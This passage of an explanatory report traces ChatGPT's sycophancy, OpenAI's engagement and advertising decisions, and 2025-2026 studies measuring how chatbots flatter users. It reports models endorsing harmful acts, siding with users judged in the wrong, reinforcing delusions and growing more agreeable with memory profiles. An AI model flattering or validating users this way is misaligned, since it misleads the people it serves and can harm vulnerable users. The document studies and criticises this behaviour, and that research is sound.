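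OpenAI and researchers at MIT had already surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small. OpenAI didn't add the reminders until months later, on the day of its August post.

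That same month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found the new model better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users were furious because they found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again within days and did not remove it from ChatGPT for good until February 2026.

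The users who protested knew what they were losing and asked for it back, and some of them may have been getting real comfort from it. Their protests complicate the view that the company was imposing flattery on people who would be better off without it. It is unclear how many users felt this way. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

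In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI, telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality, and adults could soon have erotic conversations. The New York Times does not report that the memo asked for more flattery, and a company can raise daily use in many harmless ways. But six months after HH, the same measure had become a company-wide target, and managers were treating a less validating model as a commercial problem.

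### Klein on companions and children

In a December 2025 interview on "The Last Invention", a podcast about AI, Klein said that the alignment problem lies in markets, geopolitics and corporations before it lies in the machines. This extends his 2023 question about whom Bing was serving. The history of HH fits his view fairly well, since OpenAI put good numbers ahead of the judgment of a team that had seen the problem. But even a company with good motives would have needed the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked.

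Klein's practical concern was companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. Technology companies had by then spent about 15 years competing for engagement, and he did not want them to try out artificial friends on children. He favored age verification and strict rules for minors, but would let adults choose for themselves.

One reason to treat children differently is that a 12-year-old has had little practice at friendship, and an AI friend that never gets bored or takes offence could be a poor way to learn it. Klein's rule would also leave the GPT-4o protesters free to choose their own company. But it would be hard to apply, because general assistants can become companions too. Adam Raine signed up for help with homework, and the same product became his confidant, so a rule for companion apps alone would have missed him. Rules for minors would have to cover general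 assistants as well. OpenAI moved partly in this direction in the autumn of 2025 by adding alerts for parents, and it planned age verification and a more restrictive model for teenagers.

The freedom Klein leaves to adults is more troublesome. Torres was 42 and Taylor was 35. Nobody in Hill's June report chose to have a delusion, and the choice to keep talking means less once a person believes the chatbot is the only one telling the truth. Mental health professionals told the Times that the people most at risk include those prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population. Strict rules for minors wouldn't help the adults in this group, but better behavior in the default model would, without requiring anyone to prove their age.

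### Yudkowsky's objection about money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has made arguments for both sides. In June 2025 he suggested to Hill that OpenAI might have primed ChatGPT to entertain delusions by optimizing it for engagement. "What does a human slowly going insane look like to a corporation?" he asked. "It looks like an additional monthly user." In October he said on Klein's show that the real money is in selling AI labour to employers.

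If he is right about the money, the comparison with social media weakens. An employer who buys an AI system to do the accounts wants them done correctly and quickly, and gains nothing if the system is charming. A company that earned most of its money from such customers would have much less reason to make users feel special, and its worst incentives would concern jobs and the race to build more capable systems.

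The prospect of selling labour to employers counts against Newton's forecast that assistants will become more addictive than social media, because it gives the companies something more profitable to do. It explains less about 2025, when the people running ChatGPT had a consumer product with its own targets and still set a goal for daily users. Selling to businesses also leaves the training problem in place, because an office worker who rates answers may prefer to hear that a spreadsheet is fine even when it has errors.

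### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Altman had once called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would try ads in ChatGPT. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that users could turn personalisation off. It also stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

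The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month. Labelled ads appeared below the answers, and OpenAI kept them off topics such as health and politics. More expensive plans had no ads. Klein had preferred a monthly fee to advertising, but Go subscribers paid a fee and still saw ads.

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chose ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of clicks. This protects users from advertisers but not from OpenAI, which holds the conversations and does the matching.

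Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned as the test began and explained why in a guest essay for the Times. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, she wrote, believing that it had nothing to sell them. She did not object to all advertising, but she worried that ads based on these conversations might manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knew how to detect. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because the ad business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules.

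Anthropic announced in February that Claude would stay free of ads and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbots that slip sales pitches into personal advice. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so forgoing ads cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. Microsoft and Google were already making billions from ads placed with the help of AI, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* (2026).

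In March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it did not publish the measures. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December the company's finance chief gave an annual rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the $3 billion figure came just after the Cyber Monday shopping spike. Even $3 billion is less than a tenth of the $35 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2026, so Yudkowsky's point about where the money comes from still holds.

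OpenAI also changed how it chose ads. In February, it said that when several advertisers fit a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October a language model was interpreting what a user wanted over several turns of conversation, and that the system was running auctions among advertisers.

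The record supports much of Klein's 2023 column. He said that advertising would pay for assistants, and it now pays for part of the most popular one. He imagined a system with reams of personal data working for the highest bidder, and ChatGPT's ad system draws on past chats and holds auctions. He also predicted that the assistant itself would do the persuading, which was the most important part of his prediction, but no one has shown that this has happened. OpenAI puts a labelled ad beneath an answer that it says the advertiser cannot influence, which is roughly how search engines have worked for decades. Outsiders could test that promise by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing the answers. They would have to keep testing, because Hitzig's warning was about later versions.

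It is still uncertain whether the ads persuade anyone. A hundred thousand advertisers have tried the platform, but Tim Hwang thought companies overpaid for online ads, so that number would not settle his doubts. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI now has ads as a reason to want more conversation. Its promise not to optimize for time spent doesn't cover the number of answers or how many days people come back.

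## Klein's 2026 argument about personalisation and the experiments that test it

On 29 March 2026 Klein wrote about AI assistants again in a New York Times column, *I Saw Something New in San Francisco*. He had worried in 2023 about an assistant that sells things to its users, but now he was worried about one that knows them well. Much of the new argument would hold even if no company ever sold an ad.

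An assistant becomes more useful the more it knows about a person, so people have a good reason to put their lives into a form that software can read. An assistant that has read someone's email, for example, can draft a reply that sounds like them. Companies don't have to trick anyone into this. But the companies that own these intimate systems want to profit from them, which again raises Klein's earlier question about whom an assistant serves. He also argues that a problem would remain even if the companies' incentives were perfect.

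Klein considers flattery only a superficial part of that problem. He thinks users are drawn more strongly to an assistant that turns their half-formed ideas into polished prose. An idea then looks finished, although perhaps only the wording has improved. An assistant with a memory can also keep reinforcing an outdated picture of its user. Suppose a woman tells her assistant in January that she wants to leave teaching. By June she has doubts, but the assistant still has the plan in memory and takes it into account when answering her questions about money and courses, which can reinforce the plan even if the assistant never praises it.

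Klein borrows an image for this from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan argued that Narcissus mistook his reflection for someone else, rather than falling in love with himself as the myth is usually told, and that this extension of himself left him numb. A person who reads their own idea in an assistant's fluent prose could likewise mistake it for agreement from a second mind.

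He also uses the term "cognitive surrender", which Shaw and Nave (2026), two Wharton School researchers, use in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* for adopting an AI's judgment as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with handing over a limited task, as people do with a calculator. The Narcissus image describes a different error, in which users get their own thoughts back rather than taking on the machine's. Both errors can happen in one conversation if the user supplies the premise, the assistant supplies the argument, and the user leaves believing they thought of it all.

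Near the end of a February interview, Klein and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had discussed how constant use of AI shapes a person's personality. Finding out would take years, and none of the experiments below lasted longer than a month.

The engagement argument applies only if a company gains when people use its product more and has trained or selected its model for that purpose. Klein's new argument depends on neither condition, so the problem would remain even with the monthly fee he recommended in 2023 and his rules for children. A good editor says when an idea is weak, which is one reply to the objection that editors and speechwriters have always returned people's ideas in better prose without making anyone numb. Researchers can measure whether assistants also point out weak ideas.

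### Agreement, apologies and the wish to return

Three days before the column, *Science* published the best-known of these experiments, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used about 3,000 general requests for advice, more than 6,500 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only forum posts where voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with these posters 51% of the time and endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time.

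The headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely" than a person to affirm a user's view. The 49 is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. On the general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper's chart gives each model's difference from that baseline, which averages 48, so the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time. A 48% increase would put the rate at only about 58%. On the forum posts the human baseline is zero, and no percentage increase on zero can produce the models' 51%. On ordinary advice, then, the models agreed more than twice as often as people did, which is a larger gap than most readers of the headline would think.

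The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who got the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the agreeable one.

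These results support the claim that flattery harms judgment, but the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Criticism may have made people more apologetic, in which case the agreeable chatbot did less damage than the comparison suggests.

Participants also trusted the agreeable chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The paper concludes that the feature causing the harm "also drives engagement". But the researchers measured only the intention people stated minutes after a single conversation, which is closer to approval than to engagement, and did not check whether they came back.

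One of the experiments with imagined disputes bears on Klein's remark about packaging. The researchers wrote some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. Whether a reply agreed with participants significantly affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but its style did not. Participants often described the agreeable models as "objective" or "honest". A company could therefore remove the gushing tone for which ChatGPT was mocked in April 2025 and leave most of the effect of agreement in place.

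### What people choose

Newton wrote in 2025 that users mostly prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers let 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then choose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Newton's claim is about right for this group, though 45% chose a less flattering assistant.

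Hall and Hart published a similar experiment in Computers in Human Behavior in October 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default behavior. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer, more developed replies and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which suggests people get the agreeable version without asking for it.

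The longer replies are harder to interpret. Hall and Hart took them as a sign of deeper thought, but people also write more when they are defending themselves. The experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision about the relationship.

A company that trains AI models on ratings needs to know what people reward when they compare answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined this at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three large collections of human choices. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28% of comparisons, less agreeable in 20%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Crowdworkers for Anthropic showed a similar lean towards agreeable answers. There was almost no such lean in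 Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries.

These are weak preferences, and they were often strongest where the user was right. But the collections differed sharply when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena voters favored the more validating answer by 23 points. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were told to judge as if they had written the request, favored it by 3 points, and the Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less validating answer. The questions differed too, so the raters may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap fits John Schulman's suspicion that problems arise when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. It also means that a company can reduce the reward for flattery by choosing different raters.

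### What a memory profile adds

The studies described so far concern flattery in general, but Klein's argument depends on what happens when an assistant knows its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, had 38 students from 11 American colleges use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from the same Reddit forum, again choosing cases where voters had blamed the author. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile based on that history. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong.

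| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

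The paper reports these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, because the outcome for each answer was yes or no. Gemini excused the user in about three out of four cases with a memory profile, up from about three out of ten without one.

The results don't quite show that a model flatters people more the better it knows them. The full history contained everything in the profile and more, yet for three of the models it had a much smaller effect than the profile did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. How accurately a model had guessed a student's personality made no significant difference. For Gemini and Llama, even unrelated conversations containing nothing about the student raised agreement somewhat.

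A second test in the same study came closer to Klein's mirror. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history, and the student rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. History alone made no significant difference. But when a model inferred the student's views very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it failed to infer them. This effect involved no praise, and readers would have trouble noticing it because an explanation slanted toward their own views may look sensible to them.

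Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested profiles on a larger scale, with 14 models and about 3,300 messages written to get a model to agree with an invented person. Placing that person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The rate rose in every model, by anywhere from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Using someone else's profile had little effect, so in this test it did matter whether the profile matched the message. The effect shrank to between 2 and 4 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

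Both studies support the claim that personalisation can increase sycophancy, and both found that the size of the increase depends heavily on the model. Neither used the memory features that companies sell. Jain and colleagues built their own profiles, and the Meta team used synthetic people. A real assistant may retrieve one relevant fact about a user, or none.

The Meta team also ran an experiment that bears on Klein's claim about perfect incentives. Companies increasingly use one AI model to grade another's answers during training. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for admirable qualities such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for "supportiveness" penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The team trained a small Llama model on instructions for 20 such qualities and, for comparison, on instructions that rewarded the opposite.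 The supportive versions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the others in 36.9%. The difference is small, and the team had picked the 20 qualities because they looked likely to cause trouble. But it arose from a goal that most people would call kind, without user ratings or any measure of engagement.

### Adopting the assistant's answer

Shaw and Nave tested cognitive surrender with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 359 people each worked on seven puzzles in a laboratory. Some worked alone, and the others could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer on some puzzles and, on others, the tempting wrong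 answer with a confident explanation.

People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Access to it raised their confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half its answers were wrong. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people, participants did better when the assistant was right and worse when it was wrong, even under time pressure or when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback.

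The figure of 79.8% overstates how often the assistant changed people's minds. The assistant gave the wrong answer that intuition suggests, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many who followed it would probably have made the same mistake without help. The drop in accuracy of about 14 points is a better measure of the harm. Because the assistant's wrong answers matched intuition, it must also have confirmed many participants' first hunches and supplied reasons for them, which makes the experiment more relevant to Klein's argument than it first appears.

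Even so, the assistant did not flatter anyone and knew nothing about the people using it. Trusting it was also reasonable for someone who did not know that the researchers had rigged it, and Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better reasoner can be the best choice. That point matters more as models improve, since a person who defers to a current model on a logic puzzle will usually be right. But whether the woman in the earlier example should leave teaching depends on what she wants, and the assistant knows only what she has told it.

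### Users who want warmth

Some people value the agreeableness that these researchers treat as a fault. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) studies LGBTQ+ people who use or avoid chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some participants disliked a "yes man", and one feared never questioning their own behavior. Others found comfort in a chatbot's agreeableness, often because they had no comparable support from people. One participant said that finding affirmation as a trans man could be slow and disheartening, and that some of the hostility came from within the LGBTQ community. This person had already been challenged plenty, so the advice that chatbots should challenge users more does not fit their situation.

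But telling someone that their identity is real differs from telling them that they were right to shout at a friend, and a model often can't distinguish the two cases because it has only one side of the story. Choice also seems to matter. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and assigned some of them to personal topics. According to the rest of the title, such support also "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. The study varied the topic and the voice rather than the amount of flattery, but a shift in preferences over a month is the kind of slow change that Klein and Clark were discussing.

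In 2026 Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which users asked Claude for personal guidance, with rates of 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The overall figure can't be compared directly with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on forum posts, because they selected cases where the user was in the wrong, and many people who ask for guidance have done nothing wrong. The spirituality figure also depends on a difficult judgment about when agreement with someone's faith becomes excessive. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the count does not show how the advice affected people.

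Lee describes a Georgia Tech experiment in which eight models held 1,280 conversations with simulated users who had delusions. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief merely to please the user cut the answers that affirmed delusions by 73.8%, and adding a step in which the model checked its own answer raised the reduction to 77%. According to Fortune (2026), a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute found that a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. Users could try this themselves by asking "Should I leave my job?" instead of saying that they are going to leave it.

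Such instructions help most against plain agreement, and the people who use them probably already want an argument. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people were less keen to use the challenging chatbot again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest dealing with the problem of the outdated self more directly, by leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction or disagreement. The woman who has doubts about leaving teaching could then get an answer that did not start from what she wanted in January.
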